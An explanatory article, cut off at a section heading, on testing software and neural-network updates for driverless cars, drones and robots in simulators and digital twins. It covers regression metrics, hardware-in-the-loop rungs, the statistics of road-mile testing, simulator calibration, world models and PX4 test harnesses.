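# Testing AI updates in digital twins and sandboxes before they reach live autonomous systems

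## What has to be tested when an autonomous system is updated

Driverless cars, delivery drones, automated aircraft and mobile robots run on software that their makers keep changing for as long as the machines are in service. An update may be new code, a retrained neural network, a corrected map or a different setting, and any of these can break something that worked before. Since a failure in traffic or in the air can kill people, developers first test an update in simulation, running the real driving or flight software with a computer model in place of some or all of the world around it. The test is more reliable the more closely the model matches the real world, and much of the field's engineering, statistics and regulation concerns how close that match is.

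Suppose a company running driverless taxis learns that its cars detect people on electric scooters too late at dusk. The fault lies in the perception model, the neural network that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Engineers collect dusk recordings, retrain the network on a large office computer and find that it does better on recordings they held back from training. They then have to convert it for the smaller computer in the car, which usually means storing its numbers less precisely and cutting some of its connections. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of interviews at nine companies, includes one engineer's report that networks can behave differently after this conversion. The engineers therefore need to test the converted network, because the good score came from the version before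 conversion.

Next the engineers replay recordings from the fleet through the new network and run the complete driving software through thousands of simulated trips. They then test the software on the car's computer in a laboratory, in a real car on a closed proving ground, and finally on public roads with a trained person behind the wheel. Reviewers weigh the results before release. If they approve, the company installs the update in part of the fleet, watches it, and extends it to the rest.

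The nine experts interviewed by Song and colleagues said they generally move from simulation to road tests, but return to earlier stages when the software or the test situations change. Seven of them were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and nobody checked their accounts against company records. According to *Safe to Deploy*, a paper by the American robotaxi company Waymo, the company puts safety-relevant software updates through the same analysis as a new city or a new vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo safety staff (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists twelve criteria for that review, including collision avoidance, cybersecurity and compliance with traffic rules.

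### Why a trained model is harder to check than code

When a programmer changes a line of ordinary code, a reviewer can trace which functions use that line and compare its behaviour with a written requirement. Retraining a network allows neither check. It can change millions of numerical weights together, and no single weight represents, for example, a scooter. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what a scooter at dusk must look like, so the training images take the place of a written specification.

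Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) report in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* that developers at Fujitsu struggle to suppress regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work, because the updates are driven by data. The researchers suppressed regression for one chosen class in a model trained on images of cars by changing the objective that the training optimises, but this method helps only with a class that someone has identified in advance.

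A common measure of such losses counts negative flips. A negative flip, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines it, is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and flips of this kind can occur even while the overall error rate falls. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model loses. In the form that *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses for language models, it reads:

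NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right)

Suppose the old perception model gets 95,000 of 100,000 test images right and the new one gets 96,000. With a negative flip rate of 1 per cent, the new model fails on 950 images that the old one got right and corrects 1,950 of the old one's errors. Whether the update is an improvement depends on what those 950 images show. If they show children half hidden by parked cars, the update has made the taxi more dangerous despite the higher score, whereas new errors on distant litter bins would probably never be noticed.

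An update can also cause failures in a part of the system that nobody changed. The path-planning software may have learned to work with the old perception model's internal signals, and a better model can arrange those signals differently. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining everything downstream from scratch, fine-tuning it from its earlier state, or leaving it frozen and "stitching" in a small layer that translates the new signals. The remedies differ in how much new software testers must examine, but all of them require another test of how the whole car drives.

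An update to the planner itself can also worsen its planning in situations the update was not meant for. *ContinualDrive* (2026) applied successive updates to learned driving planners, each aimed at one group of situations, and measured the error in the planned path on the other six groups. An update on scenes in which the car stands still increased the error of a planner named PlanTF on the other groups by a median of 0.49 metres over 12 runs, which the study counts as mild. The same update made one version of another planner, Diffusion Planner, collapse, and the next update in the series undid the collapse. These are errors in planned paths, not crashes, but they show that testing only the situations an update was meant for can miss errors it causes elsewhere.

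### Simulations, twins and test harnesses

A simulation is any computer model that reproduces how something behaves over time, from a few equations for a braking car to a rendered city with traffic. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin more narrowly, as a virtual model that is continually updated with data from its physical counterpart, can predict beyond existing data, and informs decisions. Information has to flow from the machine to the model and back. The term emerged around 2010 in planning work at NASA, where it meant a simulation that would follow one particular flying vehicle through its life. Several experts told the National Academies' committee that the field has no agreed definition.

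Many engineers use "digital twin" much more loosely, for any detailed simulation. Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*, insist that a twin represents a product as built and receives data from it, whereas a design model shows the product as it could be. The twin of their own self-driving shuttle at Tallinn University of Technology is largely a three-dimensional model with the same sensor layout, which drives around a virtual copy of the test area. For testing, the useful definition lies between the strict and loose ones: a virtual copy of one particular system or place, updated with measured data so that it continues to match the original. A twin of one taxi in a fleet, for example, would reproduce that taxi's worn brakes, whereas a generic simulated taxi would have brakes that perform to the manufacturer's specification.

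The simulator needs a test harness, the software and hardware that feed inputs to the system under test, record what it does and decide whether it passes. In the Tallinn set-up, the harness takes a description of a situation, has the simulator produce sensor readings, sends these to the driving software, returns the resulting steering and braking commands to the simulator, and writes a report. A sandbox is a test environment with no connection to live systems, so a failure inside it, such as the release of a faulty map, does no harm outside.

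The Tallinn harness feeds the system's commands back into the simulated world, so what the system does changes what its sensors pick up next. This makes it a closed-loop test. Log replay, which re-runs a recorded situation with the new version in place of the old, is usually open-loop. If the new perception model would have made the taxi brake half a second earlier for a scooter, the recording continues unchanged. Replay is therefore good for testing whether the network detects the scooter but poor for testing whether the taxi avoids it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, reports that open-loop and closed-loop tests can differ on which inputs cause failures.

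All of these tests refer to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as road type, weather, speed and signal quality. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised. Conditions are degraded when fog, wear or a lost satellite signal makes them worse without anyone's intent, and contested when an opponent makes them worse on purpose, for instance by jamming the signal.

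### The rungs between simulation and road

Testers move from a fully simulated world to the real one by replacing the simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. The driving software is real at every stage below.

| Rung | Onboard computer | Vehicle and its motion | Sensor readings | Road and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop (SiL) | office machine or server | simulated | simulated | simulated |
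| Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) | real | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | real | real | simulated | simulated scene, while the car moves on an empty track or a test bench |
| Mixed reality | real | real | real, with virtual objects inserted | real road, some virtual road users |
| Live test | real | real | real | real |

Software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing is cheap and runs in parallel on as many machines as the company will pay for, but it cannot expose hardware faults or delays. Suppose the new perception model needs an extra tenth of a second per image on the car's own computer. At 50 kilometres per hour, the taxi travels another 1.4 metres in that time. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing would detect this delay. It can also reproduce traffic on the car's internal network, which may link more than 80 small control computers. Messages on such a network carry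 checksums and running counters, so editing a recording and playing it back corrupts it. Pikner and colleagues instead simulate the controllers, which then generate valid traffic for the real unit being tested. Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing adds real tyres and steering, and mixed reality adds real sensor data, so that a real taxi can brake for a simulated scooter rider.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the name of a rung does not fix which parts of a test are real, and they classify each study separately by its scenario (the road and the weather), other road users, perception, localization, actuation and control computer. One ViL platform in their survey, AD-VILS, combined a real car's movement and positioning with simulated sensor input. Another set-up, Sim-on-Wheels, kept the real sensors and added virtual traffic. This difference matters for the dusk-scooter update because a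 test with simulated camera images gives little evidence of how the new network handles real ones.

### Why road miles alone cannot settle the matter

It would be simpler to drive the updated taxi on real roads until the numbers spoke for themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out for the RAND Corporation how long that would take. American drivers cause, or at least are involved in, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate F of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a car has the failure rate F, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs enough clean miles to push that chance down to 1 − C:

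n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

For 95 per cent confidence and a rate this small, the expression is very nearly ln(20) / F, or 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles, according to the version of the formula that allows for failures. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only put an upper limit on it, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

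Ladkin (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, that two pairs of authors in aerospace preceded this work by almost a quarter of a century. The calculation rules out road testing only for deaths. Injuries are reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without one, which the fleet of 100 covers in about two months. But if a company issues a new version every month, such a fleet drives each version fewer than 2 million miles, which is too few even for the injury test.

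Simulation lets engineers choose which situations to test. They can stage the encounter with the scooter at dusk ten thousand times, at different speeds and in different light, instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. A developer cannot simply add simulated miles to n, however, because the formula counts miles driven in the real world, where the deaths would happen.

The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout the 275 million miles, which is no longer true after an update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that evidence for a reliability claim has to come from the same version of the software that the claim is about. It adds that data from earlier versions will probably not help with machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how they work.

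*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) includes a calculation of how much driving an updated system could need. Version A could support a claim of being 100 times safer than human drivers after 69 million miles without a death. (That is far fewer than the RAND formula would require, because the calculation also credits prior confidence that the engineers met their safety goal.) The assessors were 80 per cent confident that version B was safer still, yet B needed 170 million miles of its own, on top of A's 69 million. B needed more because "probably better than A" is a weaker starting point than direct confidence in B's engineering, and a cautious assessor has to allow for the 20 per cent chance that B is worse.

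Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo uses data from earlier approved versions of its system as long as the data remain relevant to how the new version behaves. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious way to combine evidence from before and after a change in operating conditions. Relying partly on older evidence seems reasonable for an update that corrects a map in one suburb. It is much harder to justify for a retrained perception model, because nobody can say in advance which of the old model's behaviours are unchanged.

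### False confidence and false alarms

That makes the test results depend on the simulator, which can mislead its users in two ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe false confidence, when the simulated world is easier than the real one and fails to expose a fault, and false alarms, when a failure in simulation does not occur in reality. Both stem from the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the matching real situation, which side-by-side tests can measure.

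In the scooter case, the same simulator could hide a real defect and create a false one. If it draws riders at dusk too crisply, without glare or motion blur, the new network could pass the test and then miss real riders. If it makes wet asphalt too shiny, it might produce a reflection that the network classifies as a second rider. The simulated taxi would then brake unnecessarily, and engineers could spend a week looking for a defect in the network when the fault is in the graphics.

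A false alarm wastes engineering time, but false confidence is more serious because the fault is then discovered on the road, perhaps in a collision. Developers see false alarms as they work and have every reason to tune the simulator to remove them, whereas nothing alerts them to the faults it misses. Steady tuning may therefore make a simulator more likely to pass updates that it should fail.

Research gives limited help in deciding which mismatches between simulation and reality matter. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, but only 61 studies report more than one of four types of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and even those do not establish which mismatches change a test's verdict. Updates make this harder because retraining can change which details of an image a network relies on. A flaw in the rendering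 of shadows that never affected the old perception model may start to affect the new one, so a simulator that was reliable for the old version has to be checked again for the new one.

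## How the virtual copy is built and calibrated

A simulator needs several parts to stage the taxi's encounter with the scooter rider: a street, a moving rider, sensor readings of both, an estimate of the taxi's position, a taxi that brakes like a real one, and a computer that takes a realistic time to decide. Engineers usually model these parts separately and from different data, so one can be badly wrong while the others are right. They calibrate each part by adjusting the numbers in its model until the output matches measurements.

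### The street and its traffic

Engineers can build the virtual street from the high-definition map that many driverless cars already use, a detailed survey of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reads the type, size and position of each object from such a map, picks a matching three-dimensional model from a library and resizes it to fit. Engineers can then check the layout against a laser scan of the real street. The usual errors are things the map leaves out, such as a skip at the kerb or a hedge that has grown over a sign.

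Other road users are harder to model because they react. The simplest method is a script, often in the standard OpenSCENARIO format, but a scripted rider crosses at 15 kilometres per hour whatever the taxi does. Car-following formulas let simulated cars react to some extent. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing, and engineers can fit its few parameters to recorded traffic. Other developers train neural networks to imitate recorded drivers.

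Waymo's *Simulation City*, a 2021 description of its simulator, uses the example of a tailgater at an intersection. The simulator draws the tailgater's behaviour at random from a distribution based on real traffic, so most tailgaters brake in time but an occasional distracted one does not. The distracted drivers matter most for safety, but the recordings contain the fewest examples of them. If simulated riders always swerve out of the way of Waymo's taxi, it will look safer in simulation than it is.

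### Sensors, and what rain does to lidar

Most simulators generate camera images with video game rendering software. For lidar, they trace each virtual laser beam to the first surface it hits, then compute the distance and the strength of the reflection. Engineers can fit the reflection model by scanning targets of known reflectivity at known distances. The model tends to work well in clear air but much less well in rain.

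*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) uses a crude method for bad weather, which deletes a random p per cent of the lidar points:

N retained = N × (1 − p/100)

Simulating rain by deleting lidar points at random gives every point the same chance of disappearing, regardless of distance. In real rain, the strength of a return falls with distance r roughly as e^(−2αr)/r², where α measures how much light the rain removes per metre. If α is 0.005 per metre, rain removes about 10 per cent of the signal from a surface 10 metres away and 63 per cent at 100 metres. Random deletion therefore removes too many points from a nearby car and too few from a distant scooter.

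The rain model in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) follows the physics more closely. It fills the sensor's field of view with spherical drops whose sizes follow measured rainfall, traces several rays inside each widening laser beam, and deletes the points lost to the rain. Rain also creates false points, which *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) simulates by adding a point wherever a beam that had returned nothing meets a simulated drop within range.

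Fitting a rain model requires measurements in rain, and even artificial rain on a test site needs calibration. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) used the same type of lidar to compare a dummy under sprinklers with a dummy in natural rain, measuring how many points came back from the dummy and how strong the reflections were. The same two measurements could calibrate a software model, although they reveal little about false points elsewhere in the scene.

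### Localization

A simulator holds the taxi's exact position, and the easiest option is to pass it straight to the driving software. This bypasses localization, the car's own estimate of where it is, which gets little attention in research. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, none treated localization as the main aspect of the reality gap, seven examined it in some form, and 105 left it out of their set-up.

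Developers who do model it often add random noise to the true position. Fresh noise at every step averages out within a second or so, whereas real satellite positioning can stay half a metre off for a long stretch of road. A better model carries part of each error over to the next step:

eₖ₊₁ = φeₖ + wₖ

Here eₖ is the position error at step k, φ is the share of the error that persists from one step to the next, and wₖ is new noise. Engineers can estimate φ and the size of the noise by driving with a much more accurate reference receiver and logging the difference between the two receivers' positions. The formula omits deliberate jamming and the sudden jumps that occur when a signal bounces off a building.

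### Vehicle dynamics and a worked fit

Models of the vehicle's motion range from a few equations to commercial programs such as CarMaker, which computes suspension movement, tyre forces and actuator delay (the time the brakes or steering take to respond to a command). Engineers work out the parameters of such a model from measured behaviour, a process called system identification. In a simple example from Tech Briefs' *Preparing Robots to Crawl on the Moon*, a team drove a rover a set distance and made the simulated rover cover it in the same time, then did the same for turning.

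Braking shows why one measurement is rarely enough. A simple model of stopping distance d from speed v is:

d = vτ + v²/(2μg)

where τ is the actuator delay, μ is the tyres' grip on the road and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose the simulator uses τ = 0.1 seconds and μ = 0.8. From 50 kilometres per hour (13.89 m/s), the simulated taxi stops in 13.7 metres, but on a damp proving ground the real one takes 16.8. An engineer could lower μ to 0.64, and the two distances would match.

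The match would be misleading. From 30 kilometres per hour (8.33 m/s), the real taxi stops in 6.7 metres and the adjusted simulation in 6.4, a difference that can turn a near miss into a collision. The distances differ because the new value of μ makes up for an error in τ.

Dividing the formula by v gives a straight line, d/v = τ + v/(2μg), so measurements at two speeds are enough to find μ and τ. The measured d/v is 1.210 seconds at the higher speed and 0.804 seconds at the lower, which gives a slope of 0.406/5.56 = 0.0730. So μ = 1/(2 × 9.81 × 0.0730), or about 0.70, and τ is about 0.20 seconds.

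The engineer should then test the model on a stop that was not used to fit it. From 80 kilometres per hour, the refitted model predicts a stopping distance of 40.4 metres. If the real taxi needs 44, the formula is missing an effect, perhaps the loss of braking force as the brakes heat up, and more tuning of μ and τ would only hide the error. Since real stops vary, engineers repeat them many times and choose the values of μ and τ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured distances.

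### Computer timing

Software-in-the-loop tests miss processing delays partly because the simulator can pause its clock until the driving software finishes. Engineers can measure processing times on the car's own computer and insert matching delays, or switch to hardware-in-the-loop testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two studies that model this timing. One fitted its delays to measurements on a real processor, and the other injected delays into the simulation.

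Using the average processing delay in the virtual copy is a common mistake. Yu and colleagues found that processing time rises with the number of objects in view. Above 40 objects, their system consistently took longer than 100 milliseconds, which they treat as the limit for safe driving. An average taken on quiet streets would miss these delays on crowded streets, where a late reaction is most likely to hurt someone. The real recordings they used for comparison contained too few crowded scenes to check the result above 40 objects.

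### Worlds built by hand

Engineers have three main ways to produce the world that the sensors observe. The oldest is to build it by hand in a simulator with explicit objects and physical rules. The most common such simulator is CARLA, a free driving simulator built on a game engine, which 45 of the 235 studies used. The main advantage of a hand-built world is that every object has a known position and speed, so the harness can detect exactly when two of them collide. However, these worlds are laborious to build and look artificial.

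NASA's Ames Research Center used this method for a twin of a research rover and the campus where it drives. *AmesDT* (Lipkis, López-Francos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in the game engine Unreal Engine 4, with the AirSim add-on for physics and weather. The team laid out buildings, roads and vegetation from satellite images. The real and simulated rovers run the same software and hardware, so researchers can repeat an experiment in both settings. The team also modified the engine to run faster than real time and to give identical results every time a test is repeated, which game engines normally do not guarantee.

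Lipkis and colleagues use AmesDT to study how well vision models developed in simulation transfer to the real world. They therefore treat mismatches between the twin and reality as data, whereas builders of a twin normally treat them as errors to correct with more data. Accordingly, they require only a "rough correspondence to real world". They report that matching satellite images to buildings took manual work and that physics that looks plausible in a game engine is not necessarily accurate. Both difficulties probably apply to most hand-built twins. Their presentation gives no figures for how closely the simulated rover follows the real one.

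ADDT (Autonomous Driving Digital Twin), a framework by Yu and colleagues, is built to find faults. A workstation runs CARLA with the map-based streets described above, while CarMaker simulates the car's motion. The driving software runs on a separate Nvidia Jetson, a small computer made for robots and vehicles, which makes this a hardware-in-the-loop test. The researchers can inject faults by dropping camera frames, tilting the camera, or flipping single bits in the processor's memory. When they dropped 1 per cent of frames, the car completed 97 per cent of its overtaking manoeuvres. When they dropped 10 per cent, it completed only 55 per cent of them, but its completion rate in simple car-following was still 94 per cent.

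Those percentages describe the simulated car. The only real data in the study are recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, which Yu and colleagues used to check computing delays. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the simulated and real delays was 0.1 (this measures how far two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical). That supports the timing model, but the study did not test overtaking with missing frames on a real car. ADDT also does not copy a particular car, so it is a digital twin only in the loose sense. The set-up costs under $5,000. The paper's abstract describes the code as already released, but its methods section describes the release as still to come.

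### Worlds rebuilt from recordings

The second method starts from a recording of a real drive. The usual technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as millions of small blurred ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. Software adjusts the ellipsoids until a virtual camera on the same route reproduces the recorded images. Engineers can then move the camera off that route to see the street from places the car never went.

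This adjustment takes about 75 minutes per scene in NuRec, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA. The company's *Instant NuRec* (2026) replaces it with a network, trained on some 40,000 driving clips, that takes about 1.5 seconds. The network first estimates the distance to points in each image and places ellipsoids at those points. It then separates things that can move from the fixed background, gives each moving ellipsoid a short path made of straight segments, and adds the sky as a distant backdrop. The result covers cameras only, and the straight segments are too coarse to capture the movement of a pedestrian's limbs. In the scooter test, the street at dusk would look right, but the rider might glide along without moving their limbs.

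Worlds rebuilt from recordings get worse as the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because the recording doesn't show the far sides of objects. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can affect a test. They took nine recorded scenes, kept one other car in each, and made it cut in, approach head-on or stand still facing the test car, with two variants of each behaviour, for a total of 54 runs. When they drew the other car from the recording alone, its image broke up as its unrecorded sides came into view, and the planner under test avoided a collision in 12 runs. The same planner avoided a collision in 34 runs when a generative model filled in the missing sides from a single photograph.

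The other car followed the same specified motions both times, so the rise from 22 to 63 per cent came from how the car was drawn. Nobody staged the 54 encounters with real cars, so it is unknown which figure is closer to the truth. The figure from the intact car probably is, since real cars look intact from the side. If so, many of the collisions in the first version were false alarms.

Some developers combine the first two methods. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive in CARLA, which keeps track of where everything is, and uses Gaussian splatting to render the camera images.

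### Generated worlds and the Waymo World Model

The third method has no stored street at all. A generative world model is a network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes usually continue. At each step it produces the next observation o from the earlier ones, the actions a of the vehicle and a description c of what the engineer wants:

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ, c)

The symbol ~ means that the model samples one of many possible continuations. The formula doesn't require objects to keep their shape or obey gravity, so they do so only as far as the network has learned these behaviors.

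In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it uses to test its driving system. The model is built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Those videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trains the model further to turn what it learned from flat video into the three-dimensional point clouds that its cars' lidar sensors would produce.

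An engineer then supplies a starting point, which can be a recorded drive, an ordinary dashcam video or a written description. The engineer can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or give the car a different route. The model generates camera images and lidar data together from these inputs. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation follows a real event at first, then switches to generated images as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. Long scenes take a lot of computation and tend to lose quality, so Waymo runs them on a more efficient variant of the model.

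Waymo claims that the model can simulate events its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and that it stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down. The announcement supports these claims with video clips, but it does not compare generated lidar with real scans, report how often simulated and real outcomes agree, or describe the network or the amount of data behind it. Comparing lidar would be difficult for the scenes converted from dashcam footage, which Waymo says are the most realistic, because a dashcam records no lidar to check the generated scan against.

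*Instant NuRec*, a paper from NVIDIA, argues that generative models of this type produce flat images without an explicit three-dimensional state, so a planner cannot move freely through the scene. Waymo's model generates lidar and responds to driving commands, which answers part of the objection, but the point about explicit state still matters for testing. A test harness connected to CARLA can look up whether two objects touched, whereas one connected to generated images may have to infer it.

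### Invented physics in tests of robots

Robotics researchers test a policy, the network that controls a robot arm, by giving a video world model a photograph of the real workspace. The policy outputs a movement, the model generates video of the predicted result, and the policy uses that video to select its next movement. After many rounds, a person or another model judges whether the robot in the video completed the task.

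Generated scenes become unreliable when the robot touches something. In *RoboWorld* (2026), they were typically stable until contact, after which objects could disintegrate or change shape. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which tests Google's robot policies inside the company's video generator, includes a case in which an object appears from nowhere. These errors are easy to spot. A worse one, which *ProWorld* (2026) calls an "interaction hallucination", occurs when the gripper misses an object but the model shows it lifting the object anyway. Such errors raise the estimated success rate and hide the policy's real failures.

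A likely cause is that training videos mostly show robots succeeding, so a reaching hand is usually followed by a successful lift. To correct this, *ProWorld* adds failed attempts, collected in a conventional physics simulator, to the training data. The judge can also make mistakes. In *RoboWorld*, one vision-language model rated videos as successes or near-successes when almost nothing in them had moved.

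### Looking real and predicting correctly

A simulator that looks realistic is not necessarily a good test of an AI system. In *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark of world models for robots, the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest for visual quality but improved little on the measures specific to robot tasks. A crude-looking simulator with the right braking distance can predict whether a taxi will stop in time better than a more realistic-looking one. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images can leave a system's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the test result when the car is close to its braking threshold.

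A more useful check is whether the simulator leads to the same decision as real-world testing. *Instant NuRec* includes a partial version of this check, in which five driving policies ranked in the same order in its worlds as in those of the slower NuRec. But two simulators from the same company can share mistakes. Tests against real robots are stronger, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that video models are useful for ranking policies even though the success rates they predict do not always match the real ones.

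A correct ranking helps to choose between an old version and an update, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to release. A simulator that overstates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points still ranks them correctly. The ranking can also be wrong if the simulator's errors favour one version. For example, if the simulator counts lifts that would fail in reality, a new policy that grasps carelessly would gain more from the error than the careful one it replaces.

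### When the copy goes stale

Calibration matches the twin to the vehicle, street and sensors as they were on the day of measurement. Suppose the taxi's tyres wear until the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.70 to 0.62. The taxi now needs 18.6 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, while its twin still stops in 16.8. Engineers can detect this drift by comparing the twin's predictions with braking data from the fleet, and refit the model once the difference exceeds the normal variation between stops. A company testing an update for a thousand taxis could also run each test with a range of values for μ, since no single value fits them all.

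Streets also change. Waymo cites the spread of scooters and other small vehicles, and the outdoor seating that appeared in parking spaces in 2020. It says it constantly updates its simulated environments with data recorded by its fleet. Reconstructing streets in seconds makes this much less work than rebuilding them by hand.

Changes to the sensors are harder to handle because they can affect the simulator's own networks. *Instant NuRec* needs further training for camera arrangements that differ much from those it was trained on, and a model that imitates one company's lidar would presumably need retraining when the company fits a new lidar. Yu and colleagues found that errors in the estimated position of objects grew with the tilt of the camera, especially for distant objects. If a knock turns the real camera by even a few degrees, a twin with the camera still at its original angle would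 therefore give results that are too good.

Recalibration can also change test results even when the driving software stays the same. If the taxi's new perception model does worse than the old one did last month, the cause may be the update or the simulator's recalibrated brake model. Engineers can tell which only by running the old version again in the recalibrated twin.

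## How a test harness runs an update against the old version

Engineers run the old and new versions through the same simulated situations and compare the results to see what the update changes. Everything except the update has to stay the same, including the simulator, its calibration, and the random numbers that generate wind and sensor noise.

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, is a convenient example because anyone can run it on a laptop and read its code. Suppose a delivery company changes the part of PX4 that brings a drone home and lands it, and wants to know whether its drones will land as reliably as before.

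### One simulated flight

The harness first loads the software. A laptop can't run the exact file that the company will install on its drones. According to an older edition of PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)*, software-in-the-loop tests use firmware generated specifically for the simulated environment, and only the hardware tests run the normal firmware. A pass on the laptop is therefore evidence about the source code, and the company still has to test the file it will ship.

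The harness then starts the autopilot from a clean state. PX4's *Integration Testing using MAVSDK* describes a test runner that launches a new copy of PX4, with fresh files, for every test. Otherwise a setting left over from one test could affect the next, and a failure might depend on the order of the tests.

Next comes the clock. In this kind of test PX4 takes the time from the simulator, in a loop called lockstep. PX4's *Gazebo Classic Simulation* sets out the steps for one free simulator:

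1. The simulator sends PX4 a set of sensor readings with a timestamp, and PX4 sets its clock to that time.
2. PX4 runs one round of calculations, estimating the drone's position and movement and working out what the motors should do.
3. PX4 sends the motor commands back.
4. The simulator, which has been waiting for the commands, moves the virtual drone accordingly and computes the next sensor readings.

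If each round covers 4 milliseconds of flight, a five-minute mission takes 75,000 rounds. Because the two programs wait for each other, the harness can run them faster than real time, or pause them while an engineer looks at the code. An older PX4 guide lists speeds of 6 to 10 times real time on a powerful desktop computer and 3 to 4 times on a notebook. At 10 times real time, one computer needs about 83 hours to fly 10,000 five-minute missions with the update, and another 83 hours to fly them with the old version. Twenty computers can finish both sets in a little over eight hours.

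The harness keeps a log of each flight. As PX4's *Simulation* explains, the simulator can also send the drone's true position, attitude and speed, which engineers compare with PX4's own estimates. This comparison helps them tell an update that steers badly from one that steers well towards the wrong place. On a real flight, they would need separate measuring equipment to make it.

At the end, the harness applies the pass or fail rule. One of PX4's sample tests sends a drone around a square and home again, then gives it 180 seconds to land and switch off its motors. The limit is in simulated time, so a slow laptop doesn't cause a failure. An update that leaves the drone hovering over its base would fail, but one that lands it hard or two metres from the pad would pass. PX4's test tools can also check the flight path and inject faults, if the test includes those steps.

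The harness can have bugs of its own. According to PX4, a test may pass despite a failed check if the check is inside a callback, a function that runs when a message arrives, unless the test writer uses a special function there. The simulator can also make a test too easy by accident. In Gazebo Classic, a virtual drone receives perfect satellite positions unless its configuration file turns on noise. An easy safeguard is to run a deliberately broken version through the harness occasionally and check that it fails.

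### What the real onboard computer adds

PX4's *Hardware Simulation* notes that a hardware-in-the-loop test on the drone's own controller exercises more of the flight code and can reveal problems that don't appear on a desktop computer. The real sensors stay off, however, so the code that reads them goes untested. PX4 also offers a simpler arrangement in which the flight controller runs the physics model itself. This needs no second computer, but it simulates only basic sensors such as satellite positioning and airspeed, with no camera or lidar. It presumably also uses some of the processor time that the engineers want to measure.

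The most obvious difference in hardware tests is timing. Processing delays that lockstep hides affect the flight, but the test has to run at normal speed. One controller would need almost 35 days per version to fly the same 10,000 missions, so companies have to choose a smaller set for hardware tests or buy many controllers.

Memory faults take longer to appear. Suppose the update fails to release 200 bytes of memory every second. A flight controller with 500 kilobytes to spare runs out after about 42 minutes, while a laptop with 8 gigabytes to spare would last more than a year. The clean start before every test makes these faults harder to find because it clears the memory, so engineers need some long runs without a restart.

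Heat has a similar effect. Many processors slow down when they get too hot, which might happen within minutes in a closed casing on a summer's day but may never happen on an air-conditioned bench. A timing test should continue until the controller's temperature stops rising, preferably with the controller in its casing.

If the update includes a neural network, the hardware test also covers the converted version of it. The usual conversion, called quantization, rounds each number x to the nearest multiple of a fixed step s:

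x ≈ s × round(x/s)

When a network is converted to eight-bit numbers, each number can take only 256 possible values. If these have to cover the range from −3 to 3, the step between them is about 0.0235. Suppose the drone's camera network gives a person on the landing pad a score of 0.503, and the software treats anything above 0.5 as a person. Rounding turns the score into 0.494, and the drone lands. Real networks round at many points, and the errors can add up or cancel out, so engineers have to run the converted network to find out which happens. A fair test compares the converted new network with the converted old one. Comparing it with the unconverted old one would mix the effects of retraining and rounding.

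Hardware tests can also show how an update performs on a faulty computer. Yu and colleagues flipped bits in different parts of the driving software in ADDT and found that the modules that control the car's movement were the most sensitive. In sharp bends, the simulated car completed 90.67 per cent of its runs with one such fault and 66.90 per cent with five.

### Deciding whether a run passed

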